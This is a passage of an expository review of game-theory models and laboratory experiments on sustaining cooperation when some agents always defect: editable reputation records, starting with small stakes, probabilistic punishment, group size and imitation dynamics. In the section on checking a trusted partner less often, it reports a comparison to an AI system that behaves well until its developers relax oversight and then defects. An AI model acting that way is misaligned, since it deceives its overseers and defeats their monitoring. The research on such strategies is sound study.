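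Clark and colleagues do not test this rule against permanent defectors, but one can estimate the damage if everyone else followed it. A permanent defector would cheat one partner, go through M mutual defections, regain its good standing and cheat again. Each victim would also lose its standing for M encounters, because its record would show that it cooperated while its partner defected. If 5% of agents were permanent defectors, roughly another 5% would be out of good standing at any time. The damage would not spread further, because the victims do not cheat anyone.

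A simple record of an agent's own actions can be enough to sustain cooperation if agents can punish without defecting. For example, they might be able to refuse to deal, which gives both sides less than mutual cooperation would. Nobody gains by refusing an honest partner, so the record need not distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Clark and colleagues show that cooperation is then possible for any G and L.

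### Records that agents can edit

All these arrangements assume that agents cannot tamper with their records, but online sellers sometimes can. A draft of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) cites evidence from Steven Tadelis that sellers have bribed and harassed buyers who left negative reviews. Chris Nosko and Tadelis found that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey suggested that far more buyers were dissatisfied.

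Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) found in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* that cooperation is impossible in any strict equilibrium if agents can erase their records. The published version of Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2025) drops the strictness requirement and lets agents erase or add individual entries. Cooperation might seem able to survive erasure, because an agent that deletes its bad reviews still cannot invent good ones, and others could reward a long list of good reviews.

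Pei proves that this fails if agents live long enough. An agent can always defect, delete the new entry and show the same record to its next partner, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects by enough to make up for what it gives up. Its prospects can improve only so far, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Once an agent has enough good reviews, another would add too little to justify cooperating.

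Pei's proof puts a number on this. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can erase entries cooperates in at most

(1 + G)/min(G, L) × δ/(1 − δ)

periods on average, even if it never dies. Here δ combines the agent's impatience with its chance of surviving to the next period. Suppose G is 1.6, L is 1, and agents would value next period's payoffs at 0.9 of today's if they were certain to survive. The limit is then about 23 periods.

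| Expected lifespan in periods | Ceiling on cooperation |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 19% |
| 1,000 | about 2.3% |
| 10,000 | about 0.23% |

Greater patience raises the limit on the number of cooperative periods, but cooperation still disappears if lifespans grow fast enough relative to patience. A better chance of surviving makes cooperation harder here because it fills the population with old agents who have nothing left to earn, whereas in most repeated games it makes cooperation easier.

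Letting agents add entries causes the reverse problem. An agent that can add any entries it likes can already show any record it could show later, so its prospects can never improve, and others can deter defection only by making them worse. If signals are noisy, an honest agent's prospects will sometimes get worse too, and this can happen only a limited number of times before they can fall no further. Long-lived agents therefore almost always defect in this case as well. If signals are perfectly accurate and agents can only add entries, full cooperation remains possible, because nobody can remove a true report of a defection.

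Agents with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation, and here erasing reverses the roles of G and L. The agents with the best records always defect, since they have nothing more to gain. Others must still cooperate with them, or a good record would have no value. If L is at least as large as G, anyone willing to cooperate with these defectors would be at least as willing to cooperate with everyone else, so the best records would bring no advantage. If G is larger, cooperating with a defector is a smaller sacrifice than cooperating with a cooperator, so good records can be rewarded.

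Pei's example divides agents into juniors, who have no good entries, and seniors, who have at least one. Seniors always defect, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. When G is 1.6, L is 1, signals are accurate, and agents live two periods on average but otherwise hardly discount the future, juniors cooperate with each other about 28% of the time, and about 35% of all actions are cooperative. When agents can only add entries, some cooperation is possible if L is larger than G, as in the models where nobody can edit records.

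These results concern equilibria that remain equilibria when agents have small private differences in what they want. This restriction excludes arrangements like Takahashi's, in which an agent treats partners differently despite being indifferent. The result for very long-lived agents holds without this restriction, and it also holds if agents can erase entries only some of the time, as long as the chance is high enough.

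A platform could wipe all the records of randomly chosen agents. In Pei's model this has the same effect as shortening agents' lives, so cooperation need not collapse completely. But the maximum cooperation rate always stays below 100%. With G at 1.6 and L at 1, it is about 93%, however often the platform wipes records.

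## Partial trust: limited stakes, probable punishment and the option to leave

Agents that have neither records nor gossip can still limit what a permanent defector takes from them. "Partial trust" here covers several ways of doing so. An agent can start with small stakes, leave a partner that cheats, punish a failure only some of the time, trade only within a small group, or check a trusted partner less often. Small stakes and the option to leave can work even when the population contains many permanent defectors. Punishing less often mainly protects honest agents that fail through bad luck, but permanent defectors can exploit it.

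### How many defectors a wary agent can tolerate

Suppose Carol and Dan are permanent partners, and Carol thinks there is a chance ε that Dan is a permanent defector. If he isn't, he plays grim trigger. By playing grim trigger herself, Carol earns 1/(1 − δ) from a rational partner and loses L once to a permanent defector. By defecting from the start, she earns 1 + G once from a rational partner and nothing from a permanent defector. Cooperating first is at least as good if

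(1 − ε)/(1 − δ) − εL ≥ (1 − ε)(1 + G),

which rearranges to

ε/(1 − ε) ≤ (δ/(1 − δ) − G)/L.

The table shows the highest tolerable ε when G and L are both 1.

| δ | Highest tolerable chance that the partner is a permanent defector |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 |

A patient agent should therefore take a chance on a partner that will probably cheat, because the agent can lose L only once and may gain a lasting relationship. A larger L makes the agent more cautious. With δ at 0.75 and L at 4, the limit falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

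The calculation assumes that Dan can't leave. If he can cheat Carol and start again with somebody who has never heard of him, losing her may do him very little harm.

### Starting with small stakes

In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) restate and extend their 1996 model of this problem. Agents in a very large population meet at random, but a pair can stay together as long as both partners wish. An agent that leaves finds a new partner immediately, and the new partner knows nothing about its past.

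If all new pairs cooperated fully from the start, an agent could cheat a different partner every period and earn 1 + G each time. To prevent this, a new relationship has to be worth less than an established one. Let V be the average payoff per period from starting again. An established partner stays honest if

δ(1 − V)/(1 − δ) ≥ G.

With δ at 0.9 and G at 1, V can be at most about 0.89.

Partners can reduce V by raising the stakes gradually. Suppose they can scale all their payoffs down by the same proportion. In this example, they could risk nothing in the first period, 88% of full stakes in the second and full stakes from then on. Starting again is then worth 0.89, just low enough to deter cheating. Ghosh and Ray prove that no other arrangement of this kind can give new partners more, so everyone loses about 11% of the value of full cooperation because partners are free to leave anonymously.

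Two new partners have a reason to skip the slow start. As long as other pairs start slowly, a cheater will have to start slowly again with its next partner, so this pair can safely begin at full stakes. But if every pair reasons this way, nobody starts slowly and cheating goes unpunished. Expensive gifts between new partners could also make starting over unattractive, but each pair would rather skip those too.

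Permanent defectors help here by giving every pair its own reason to be careful. Suppose they make up 40% of the agents looking for partners, with G and L at 1 and δ at 0.9. A rational agent that cheated every new partner at full stakes would average 1.2 per period, more than an honest relationship can yield. If new partners instead start at 72% of full stakes and move to full stakes after one successful period, cheating every new partner yields about 0.87, the same as an honest agent can expect, so it has no advantage. An established partner that cheats gains 1 but loses about 1.2 by having to start again.

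With too few permanent defectors, the arrangement fails. If they are only 20% of the agents looking for partners, starting again is worth about 0.92 per period, so an established partner gains 1 by cheating and loses only about 0.7. For the arrangement to work in this example, at least a third of the available partners must be permanent defectors. Ghosh and Ray prove that such a threshold exists generally. They also show that when pairs have enough reason to start small, no other sustainable arrangement would be better for patient agents.

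Cooperation can survive even when a large share of agents are permanent defectors, because partners can start with tiny stakes. A permanent defector will still defect and reveal itself, while its partner loses almost nothing. The test works less well against a patient cheat that cooperates while the stakes are small and defects when they rise. Ghosh and Ray suggest that in a population with many levels of patience, agents would need to learn about one another in several steps, but they have not fully worked out that case.

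Lenders sometimes behave this way. Irfan Aleem found that lenders in Pakistan's Chambar district gave new clients small "testing loans". Ghosh and Ray also cite studies from Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar in which the terms of trade or credit improved as relationships grew older. These findings fit the theory, but a lender would also start small if it only wanted to find out whether an honest borrower could afford to repay.

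### When the stakes cannot be small

Some tasks can't be done on a small scale. Rob and Yang (2006) study this case in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, where partners can only cooperate fully or defect. Some agents in the population are rational, some always defect and some always cooperate. Partners leave after a defection, and chance events break up some of the other pairs.

Permanent defectors never keep a partner, so they make up a larger share of the agents looking for one than of the whole population. If 5% of all agents are permanent defectors and 2% of successful pairs break up by chance each period, permanent defectors make up about 55% of the agents looking for a partner. A rational agent should therefore judge a stranger by the mix of agents looking for partners rather than the mix in the whole population.

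Rob and Yang find that rational agents will all cooperate with strangers only if the share of permanent defectors is within a certain range. If the share is too low, a cheat quickly finds another honest partner, and if it is too high, finding an honest partner takes so much time and lost payoff that rational agents stop trying. With G and L at 1, δ at 0.99 and a 2% chance of an accidental break-up, all rational agents can cooperate in their model when between about 4.6% and 92% of the population are permanent defectors. Below the lower limit, some cooperation may still be possible if a few rational agents also defect, because this makes good partners harder to find.

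Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, show how agents can create a cost of leaving without any permanent defectors. New partners both defect for T periods and then cooperate for as long as the relationship lasts. An agent that cheats has to go through this trust-building phase again with somebody else. Let s be the chance that both partners survive to the next period, and suppose agents have no other reason to discount the future. The phase is long enough if

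s + s² + … + sᵀ ≥ G.

When s is 0.9 and G is 1, it must last two periods. Agents then earn 81% of what they would earn by cooperating from the start.

A mixture of strategies can do better. In one of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's examples, nearly nine in ten agents cooperate immediately, while the rest defect in the first period of each relationship. Two early defectors who meet stay together and cooperate afterwards, but an early defector who meets an immediate cooperator exploits that partner once, and the pair separates. The risk of meeting an early defector gives established partners a reason to stay together, much as permanent defectors did in the other models. Agents earn about 99% of the full cooperation payoff on average, compared with 90% if they all waited one period, but G is only about 0.09 in this example.

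A waiting phase is a poor defence against permanent defectors because everyone defects during it, so nobody can identify them. If Bob always defects and Carol waits two periods before cooperating with him, she still loses L when she first cooperates. A small initial stake would have exposed him in the first period.

### When more honest agents reduce cooperation

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, describe another way that having fewer potential cheats can reduce cooperation. In their model, each agent plays twice, first when young with an old partner and then when old with a young partner. An agent that cheats a cooperator gets a public mark on its record, and honest agents cooperate with everyone who has no such mark. Rational agents always defect when old, since they will not play again, but when young they may cooperate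 to keep a clean record so that they can exploit a trusting partner later.

When G is below 1, having more honest agents increases cooperation. When G is 1 or more, the same population can have three equilibria. Suppose G is 2 and 60% of agents are honest. The rational young agents may then all cooperate, all defect, or split, with 37.5% of them cooperating. The outcome depends on what they expect the next generation to do. A clean record is worth 3 if every young agent will trust it, but 1.8 on average if only honest agents will.

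In the split equilibrium, raising the share of honest agents from 55% to 60% lowers cooperation among young agents, including the honest ones, from about 85% to 75%. Cooperation falls because honest agents make a clean record more valuable. This equilibrium requires some rational agent to be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and when there are more honest agents, fewer rational ones have to cooperate to make that agent indifferent.

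The split is unstable, which makes this result less worrying. If the share of rational agents who cooperate rose slightly, the others would want to join them until they all cooperated, and if it fell slightly, they would all end up defecting. In the other two equilibria, adding honest agents never reduces cooperation. Li and Lukyanov also note that a population could move from full cooperation to the defecting equilibrium as its share of honest agents rises, but nothing in their model explains why the rise would change expectations in this way.

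They also find that randomly erasing marks never increases cooperation. In their model, only deliberate cheating leaves a mark, so erasing one just weakens the penalty for cheating. Forgiveness is more useful when an honest agent can look guilty by accident.

### Punishing only some of the time

Fudenberg and Wolitzky model encounters that can fail even when both partners cooperate, as when an honest seller's parcel gets lost in the post. An encounter always fails if either partner defects. Future partners can look up an agent's past successes and failures, but they can't see who caused a failure.

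Under their version of the contagion strategy, agents punish a failure only with some probability. A random draw, which future partners can also see, determines whether each agent involved in a failure keeps its good standing or loses it permanently. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and all other pairs defect. Ellison's amnesties ended punishment for everyone at once, whereas under this strategy most failures never lead to punishment.

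Some innocent agents still suffer, because an agent in good standing must defect against a partner that has lost its standing. Their encounter then fails, and the first agent may lose its own standing as a result. A fixed pair avoids this because only its own failures affect it. The table compares the highest average payoffs for long-lived agents, as a percentage of the payoff from permanent cooperation. It assumes that agents don't randomise their actions and that partners don't settle for mutual defection when cooperation would also be self-enforcing.

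| Failures despite cooperation | G | Community | Community where agents can refuse to deal | Fixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 88% | 95% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 69% | 89% | 94% |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0% | 83% | 91% |

When G is 0.5, the community can't cooperate at all once more than one in nine honest encounters fails. When G is above 1, it can't cooperate at any failure rate. Letting agents refuse to deal helps because a refusal doesn't count as a failure, so agents can avoid partners in bad standing without endangering their own standing.

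Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are relatively better at supporting low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job, while fixed partners are better suited to high-stakes ones. Their conclusion assumes that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from cooperation as the stakes rise. They say this assumption is standard but know of no direct evidence for it.

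The model contains no permanent defectors, and the strategy would let such agents cheat often. Suppose agents live for 100 periods on average, G is 0.5 and 5% of honest encounters fail. An agent then has only about a 0.6% chance of losing its standing after each failure. A permanent defector would spend about 63% of its life in good standing, cheating nearly everyone it met. It would earn about as much as an honest agent, because the punishment is only just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

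One can estimate that, with L also at 0.5 and long-lived agents, the strategy could cope with 1% of agents being permanent defectors if punishment were slightly more likely. If 10% were permanent defectors, no probability of punishment would work, because any probability high enough to deter cheating would also make so many honest agents lose their good standing that it would no longer be worth protecting.

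### Passing a refusal on

Dilmé (2016), in *Helping Behavior in Large Societies*, finds a pattern of helping that can survive some permanent defectors even without records. In each anonymous pair, one agent can accept a small loss to spare the other a larger one. In a large population, an agent usually repeats the action it took or received in the previous period, with small departures that keep it indifferent between helping and refusing.

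A simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why this differs from ordinary contagion. Suppose each agent does to its next partner what its last partner did to it. If Bob cheats Alice, she cheats Carol in the next period, and Carol then cheats somebody else. Bob's defection leads to one defection in the next period instead of two, and Alice goes back to cooperating if Carol cooperated with her. The defection keeps moving through the population and may return to Bob.

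With 100 agents and G and L both equal to 1, this threat deters Bob if δ is at least 0.99. He needed the same patience when Alice could recognise him and nobody else punished him. If the agents are more patient, they must sometimes forgive. Otherwise they will strictly prefer to cooperate and won't pass the defection on.

The arrangement works only in the special case where helping lowers an agent's immediate payoff by the same amount whatever has happened before. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that G equals L. The condition keeps an agent indifferent whatever it expects its partner to do, as in Takahashi's belief-free equilibria.

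Unlike the usual contagion strategies, Dilmé's equilibria generally survive the presence of some agents who never help, as well as mistakes and the arrival of new agents, if these disturbances are small enough in total. But permanent defectors keep introducing new refusals, so the population can't reach full cooperation in the long run. The anti-folk theorem should still apply when the number of permanent defectors is hard to predict, in which case little cooperation would be possible in a very large population.

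### Smaller groups

Agents can also limit how many strangers they deal with. Under contagion strategies, the best group size was about 20 when each agent had a 5% chance of being a permanent defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that a larger community can split into smaller groups. If 1,000 such agents split into 50 groups of 20, about 18 groups on average will contain no permanent defector, and a collapse in another group won't affect them.

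If gains per agent are again proportional to group size, groups of 5 and groups of 50 each produce only a little more than half the expected gains of groups of 20. Groups of 5 have less to gain from trade, and groups of 50 usually contain a permanent defector.

The groups must also exclude outsiders. Otherwise a permanent defector could move from one group to the next, and a collapse could spread with it. Ghosh and Ray note that forming long-term relationships only within an ethnic group or caste also makes new partners harder to find, which gives agents more reason to keep the ones they have.

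### Checking a trusted partner less often

So far, we have assumed that agents can see at no cost whether an encounter went well. In practice, a buyer may have to pay an expert to find out whether a watch is genuine. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a reduction in this kind of checking. This separates trust from cooperation, since an agent can cooperate while still checking everything its partner does.

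The model has a population of 100 agents that play the same partner for an average of 50 rounds and tend to copy more successful strategies. A trusting agent begins with tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then repeating its partner's last action. It checks that action each time, which lowers its payoff. Once it has seen three more cooperative actions than defections, it cooperates without checking in three quarters of the remaining rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. With a cooperative partner, it checks only about 15 times in 50 rounds.

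The trusting agent loses L only once to a partner that always defects, because such a partner never earns its trust. A partner that cooperates until it is trusted and then defects is more dangerous, because it can exploit the agent for about four rounds before a check catches it. If the agent checked in only 4% of the later rounds, the exploitation would last about 21 rounds. Perret and colleagues compare this partner to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

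In the prisoner's dilemma example, the trusting strategy was most common when monitoring had an intermediate cost. Adding both this strategy and the one designed to exploit it increased cooperation at every monitoring cost tested, although permanent defection was the most common strategy when monitoring was expensive.

The trusting strategy also handled mistakes better than tit-for-tat did, because agents overlooked any that occurred in rounds they didn't check. It increased cooperation most when agents made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of rounds. Reducing the later checks to 4% of rounds lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though it helped in games with less temptation to defect.

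The defectors in this model can switch strategy when they see others doing better, so the results don't show how much cooperation would survive alongside defectors that never switch. A trusting agent paired with such a defector would keep giving up some of its payoff to check it until the game ended. If the agent could leave, it could avoid that loss by looking for another partner after the first defection.

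## What people do in randomly matched groups

In laboratory games, people cooperate much less with partners who change every round than with fixed partners, even when the theory allows full cooperation with both. The difference is smaller in very small groups. In these games, δ is the chance of another round, so a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average.

### Groups of fourteen and groups of four

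Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, ran sessions of about ten games each with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In some sessions participants kept the same partner for a whole game, and in others the computer drew a new anonymous partner every round. G and L were both 1 and δ was 0.9, which makes the contagion strategy an equilibrium in any group of up to 30.

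In the first round of the first game, participants cooperated at similar rates with fixed partners (48%) and randomly matched ones (43%). Between the first and second halves of the session, cooperation rose from 46% to 63% with fixed partners and fell from 11% to 5% with randomly matched ones.

In four other sessions, Duffy and Ochs switched the matching rule partway through without warning. Groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs stopped almost at once when their partners began to change. Groups that had been defecting under random matching started cooperating as soon as they had fixed partners. The same people played under both rules, so differences in character can't explain the change in cooperation.

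Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found far more cooperation among anonymous strangers. Students at Purdue University played in groups of four, with G and L both 1/3 and δ at 0.95. They cooperated 60% of the time, and the rate rose from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two.

| Experiment | Matching and information | Group size | δ | G and L | Cooperation |
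|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | Fixed pairs | 14 | 0.9 | 1 | 55% |
| | Random, anonymous | 14 | 0.9 | 1 | 7.5% |
| | Random, anonymous | 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 15% |
| | Random, partner's last action shown | 14 | 0.9 | 1 | 17% |
| Camera and Casari | Random, anonymous | 14 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 24% |
| | Random, anonymous | 4 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 60% |
| | Random, all actions shown without identities | 4 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 59% |
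| | Random, option to pay to punish | 4 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 74% |
| | Random, all actions shown with identities | 4 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 82% |

Camera and Casari suggest that the difference arose because their payoffs favoured cooperation more, their games lasted longer, and their groups were smaller. They also never put the same two participants in a group together for more than one game. Duffy and Ochs reshuffled the same participants all session, so a bad experience in one game could affect the next.

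Group size probably accounts for much of the gap. When Camera and Casari ran extra sessions with groups of 14, cooperation fell to 24%, although these participants played only one game and so could not learn from earlier ones. Duffy and Ochs found no statistically significant difference between groups of 6 and 14, but they ran only three sessions with one size and four with the other, so they could have detected only a large difference.

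The patience that cooperation requires doesn't explain the effect of group size. With Camera and Casari's payoffs, the δ needed to deter a first defection under contagion is 0.44 in a group of four and, by a rough calculation, about 0.65 in a group of 14. Both are far below 0.95, although in the larger group punishing would be worthwhile for victims only with the prospect of an amnesty. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) isolate this kind of effect in a different repeated game by keeping the minimum δ constant as they add players.

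A simpler explanation is that a larger group is more likely to contain someone who defects at the start. In the first round, 74% of participants in the groups of four cooperated, and in 36% of the groups all four did. If 14 people each had a 74% chance of cooperating, all of them would do so about 1% of the time.

### Whether the cheated punish strangers

If everyone had followed the contagion strategy after the first round, cooperation over a 20-round game would have averaged about 40% in Camera and Casari's groups of four and 5% in their groups of 14. The actual rates were 60% and 24%. Defection therefore spread less than it would have under strict contagion.

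Defection did spread in the anonymous groups of four, though. Camera and Casari estimate that being cheated made a participant 43 to 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate with later partners. The effect had not noticeably faded after five rounds. Some of this persistence may come from further cheating, which is likely in a group where someone has already cheated.

*Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2012) found that grim trigger described individuals' play badly, with about 40% of actions not fitting the strategy. An earlier version, *Cooperative Strategies in Groups of Strangers*, reports that grim trigger described average play well. Both findings can be true. If half of all victims stopped cooperating for good and the other half carried on as before, the victims' average cooperation rate would drop permanently by 50 percentage points, even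 though no individual's rate had changed by that amount.

Camera and colleagues also found that systematic defectors did not drive out systematic cooperators. This makes a group more resistant to permanent defectors than the theory of contagion suggests. It also weakens the threat meant to deter defection, because a defector can expect some others to keep cooperating.

People respond mainly to what happens to them. When participants could see every action in the group but not who took it, a defection by their own partner lowered cooperation in the next round by about 31 points, compared with about 8 for a defection elsewhere in the group. Seeing the whole group's actions did not raise overall cooperation.

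When participants could identify their partners, they became about 41 percentage points less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cheated them, but they treated everyone else much as before. They largely ignored the full record they had of how each partner had treated others. They didn't need it to deter cheating, because the groups had only four members, and with these payoffs and a δ of 0.95, punishment by the victim alone can deter cheating in groups of up to 58. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well records work where victims can't deter cheating on their own.

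Participants also seemed to prefer punishing the offender to punishing strangers. In one condition they could pay 5 points to take 10 from their partner after seeing the partner's choice. A selfish agent would never do this, because it costs money and the anonymous partner may not come back for some time. Yet cooperators paid to punish in 58% of the encounters in which their partner defected. Those who paid cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who didn't. The people who chose to punish may already have been more cooperative, but Camera and Casari think the option helped mostly by giving victims an alternative to defecting. Because of the cost of punishing, participants achieved only 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 82% when they could see identities.

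Little in either experiment resembled Ellison's amnesty. Everyone saw the random number that decided whether the game continued, and they could have used it as a signal to start cooperating again. Camera and Casari found no such recovery. In Duffy and Ochs's sessions, cooperation jumped at the start of each new game, when a few participants tried cooperating again, but some of them gave up as the session went on.

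### How many cooperators a conditional cooperator needs

Duffy and Ochs asked 42 participants how many of the 13 others in their session would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves. Fourteen answered that they would never cooperate. The median answer among the other 28 was eight.

That requirement is hard to meet when a third of the group never cooperates. If all 28 conditional cooperators had cooperated, each would have seen about eight others cooperate in an average session, barely enough for the typical participant. Those who wanted more would have stopped, leaving too few cooperators for the rest. Participants expected even less cooperation than this, because they had just played a single round in which only 26% cooperated, and they knew the result for their own session. In the repeated games that followed, the conditional cooperators cooperated 6.5% of the time and the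 others 1.4%.

Most of these people were willing to cooperate under some conditions, but they behaved almost like the ones who weren't, even when nobody had cheated them first.

### Programmed partners and persistent cooperators

Replacing some participants with computer programs removes uncertainty about what others will do. In an early experiment that Duffy and Ochs describe, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play against a program that followed either tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Participants cooperated more when another round was more likely, but far from always.

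In *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) randomly divided a population of fixed size M into groups of n players each round for a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma. A larger n makes the contagion strategy easier to sustain, because more agents see each defection and start punishing sooner. When one person played with M − 1 robots that followed this strategy, people did cooperate more in larger groups. Cooperation fell significantly when the population included more humans.

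This suggests that people understand the threat of contagion well enough to respond to it when they can rely on it, which they can't do among other people. But the robots were committed to punishing, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an agent that always defects.

Committed cooperators can also change what others do. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 games over 20 weekdays. In each game, players were randomly paired and stayed with the same partner for exactly ten rounds. Selfish players who expect each other to be selfish should defect in every round, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

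For several days the participants defected earlier and earlier, but this trend stopped after about a week. Mao and colleagues found that roughly 40% of participants were "resilient cooperators", who never defected first even though the majority kept exploiting them near the end of each game. They gave selfish players a reason to cooperate for most of the game, because defecting early meant losing the remaining rounds of cooperation. According to the blog Decision Science News, participants earned 84% of the maximum they could have earned together.

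The resilient cooperators made up a smaller share (40 percent) than the two thirds of Duffy and Ochs's participants who named a condition for cooperating, but they had the advantages of being willing to cooperate first and of keeping each partner for ten rounds, so a partner who cheated early lost something. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such people could stabilise cooperation when partners change every round.

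The mix of people in a group can affect cooperation even when games have no fixed end. In experiments with 1,074 participants, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi found substantially more cooperation in groups made up only of prosocial people (*Social Preferences under the Shadow of the Future*, 2023).

### Predictions about records

Heller and Mohlin compare their theory of records with earlier experiments in an appendix. They expect more cooperation when L is larger than G. In experiments where G equaled L and participants saw three to six of their partner's past actions, cooperation was typically between 50% and 75%. They knew of only one experiment with unequal values, by Gong and Yang, who set G at 0.8 and L at 0.4. Cooperation in that experiment was between 30% and 50%, even though participants saw ten of their partner's past actions and some information about that partner's partners.

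This fits the prediction, but the evidence comes from one experiment that differed from the others in several ways. Its G of 0.8 is also above (1 + L)/2, which is 0.7 here, and Heller and Mohlin expect cooperation to fail in that range when observers see both sides' actions. The low rate could therefore support either of their conditions.

They knew of no data for observers who see only that a match ended in conflict. In a similar condition run by Duffy and Ochs, participants saw the average payoff from their partner's last match, which showed how many of the two players had defected but not which one. They cooperated 18% of the time. But G and L were both 1, which puts the game exactly on the boundary between success and failure, and the theory requires observers to see at least two matches.

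In fixed pairs, a larger L reduces cooperation, but Heller and Mohlin predict the reverse for random matching with visible records. Comparing Camera and Casari with Duffy and Ochs can't settle whether this prediction is right, because G, L, δ and group size all differ between the two studies. The sharpest test would be to raise L and hold everything else constant.

Heller and Mohlin also predict that people will forgive one visible defection more readily than two. Participants in the experiments they review did defect more often as they saw more defections, but almost any theory of reputation would predict that.

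Records may also fail to raise cooperation when people have to produce them. In a later experiment with strangers, participants could request information about past conduct or help create a public record of it. They used both options heavily, yet groups that could contribute to a public record cooperated less than groups with no monitoring.

### What small groups and short games leave untested

Heller and Mohlin recommend groups of at least ten people and games of around 50 rounds. Duffy and Ochs used large enough groups, but their games averaged only ten rounds. Camera and Casari mainly used groups of four, with games of about 20 rounds. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, note that researchers have mostly studied reputation and punishment in relatively small groups.

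Some of the theory barely constrains groups this small. Recognising partners without communication stops working when (1 − δ)N is large, but it was only 0.2 in Camera and Casari's groups of four and 1.4 in Duffy and Ochs's groups of 14. If each of 14 agents has a one in three chance of being a permanent defector, the simple ceiling from the anti-folk theorem is about 92% with Duffy and Ochs's payoffs, so the 7.5% they observed is consistent with the theorem but isn't evidence for it.

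An experiment could test the theorem more directly by mixing programmed defectors into a large group, telling some participants exactly how many there are and others only the odds. In theory, only those who know the exact number can sustain much cooperation. Gossip needs a separate test, because participants in both main experiments could not talk to each other, so they could not pass on a blacklist.

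## Spread by copying and by learning from reward

The threat of punishment can't deter agents that copy others or repeat rewarded behaviour until they have been punished or have seen the effects of punishment. How far defection spreads among these agents depends mostly on the rule they use to update their behaviour, and a small change to that rule can reverse the outcome.

### Copying whoever earns more

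In a common model of copying, an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent. If the other agent earned more by an amount d, the first one adopts its strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)).

The strength of selection, β, sets how much earnings affect copying. When β is 0, an agent is as likely to copy as not, whatever the earnings. When β is large, agents nearly always copy a higher earner and almost never copy a lower one.

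In the earlier example with 90 cooperators and 10 defectors, a defector earns about 0.97 more per period than a cooperator. With β at 1, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector switches about 73% of the time, and a defector that compares itself with a cooperator switches about 27% of the time. If every agent makes one comparison, between six and seven cooperators start defecting and two or three defectors start cooperating, which leaves about 86 cooperators.

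The decline continues because defectors keep earning more than cooperators. Their lead is xG + (1 − x)L in a large population where a share x cooperates. Everyone's earnings fall as defection spreads, but agents compare their earnings with one another's, not with what they earned before. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) reports a run of the standard equations that began with 95% cooperators and still ended in full defection. Letting agents choose how often to cooperate doesn't help either, according to earlier results cited in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020).

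### A few committed agents

A few agents that always cooperate can prevent this if earnings have little influence on whom the others copy. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) adds y committed cooperators for every ordinary agent. When an ordinary agent updates, it picks an agent to copy from the whole population, with probability proportional to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection, between 0 and 1.

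Suppose all ordinary agents cooperate and one tries defecting. Its weight as a model is 1 + wG, compared with 1 for a cooperator. But the committed cooperators are extra models for cooperation who never switch, and they add y to its weight. Everyone ends up cooperating if

G ≤ y/w.

Masuda sets L to zero. With 5 committed cooperators per 100 ordinary agents and w at 0.1, all the ordinary agents cooperate for any G up to 0.5. If w is 1 instead, only about 10% of them cooperate when G is 0.5. Real people may be somewhere in between. In one experiment Masuda cites, people failed to copy the best performer about 30% of the time.

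Masuda's model contains no committed defectors, but one can add them to his equation. The table shows the result when w is 0.1 and G is 0.5.

| Committed cooperators per 100 ordinary agents | Committed defectors per 100 ordinary agents | Ordinary agents that cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | about 70% |
| 5 | 5 | about 44% |

Committed defectors have no effect when there are no committed cooperators, because ordinary defectors take over anyway. When there are committed cooperators, committed defectors counteract their influence, and one for every five is enough to lower cooperation by 30 percentage points. If earnings had no influence on copying, the two groups would have equal and opposite effects, and equal numbers of each would leave half of the ordinary agents cooperating.

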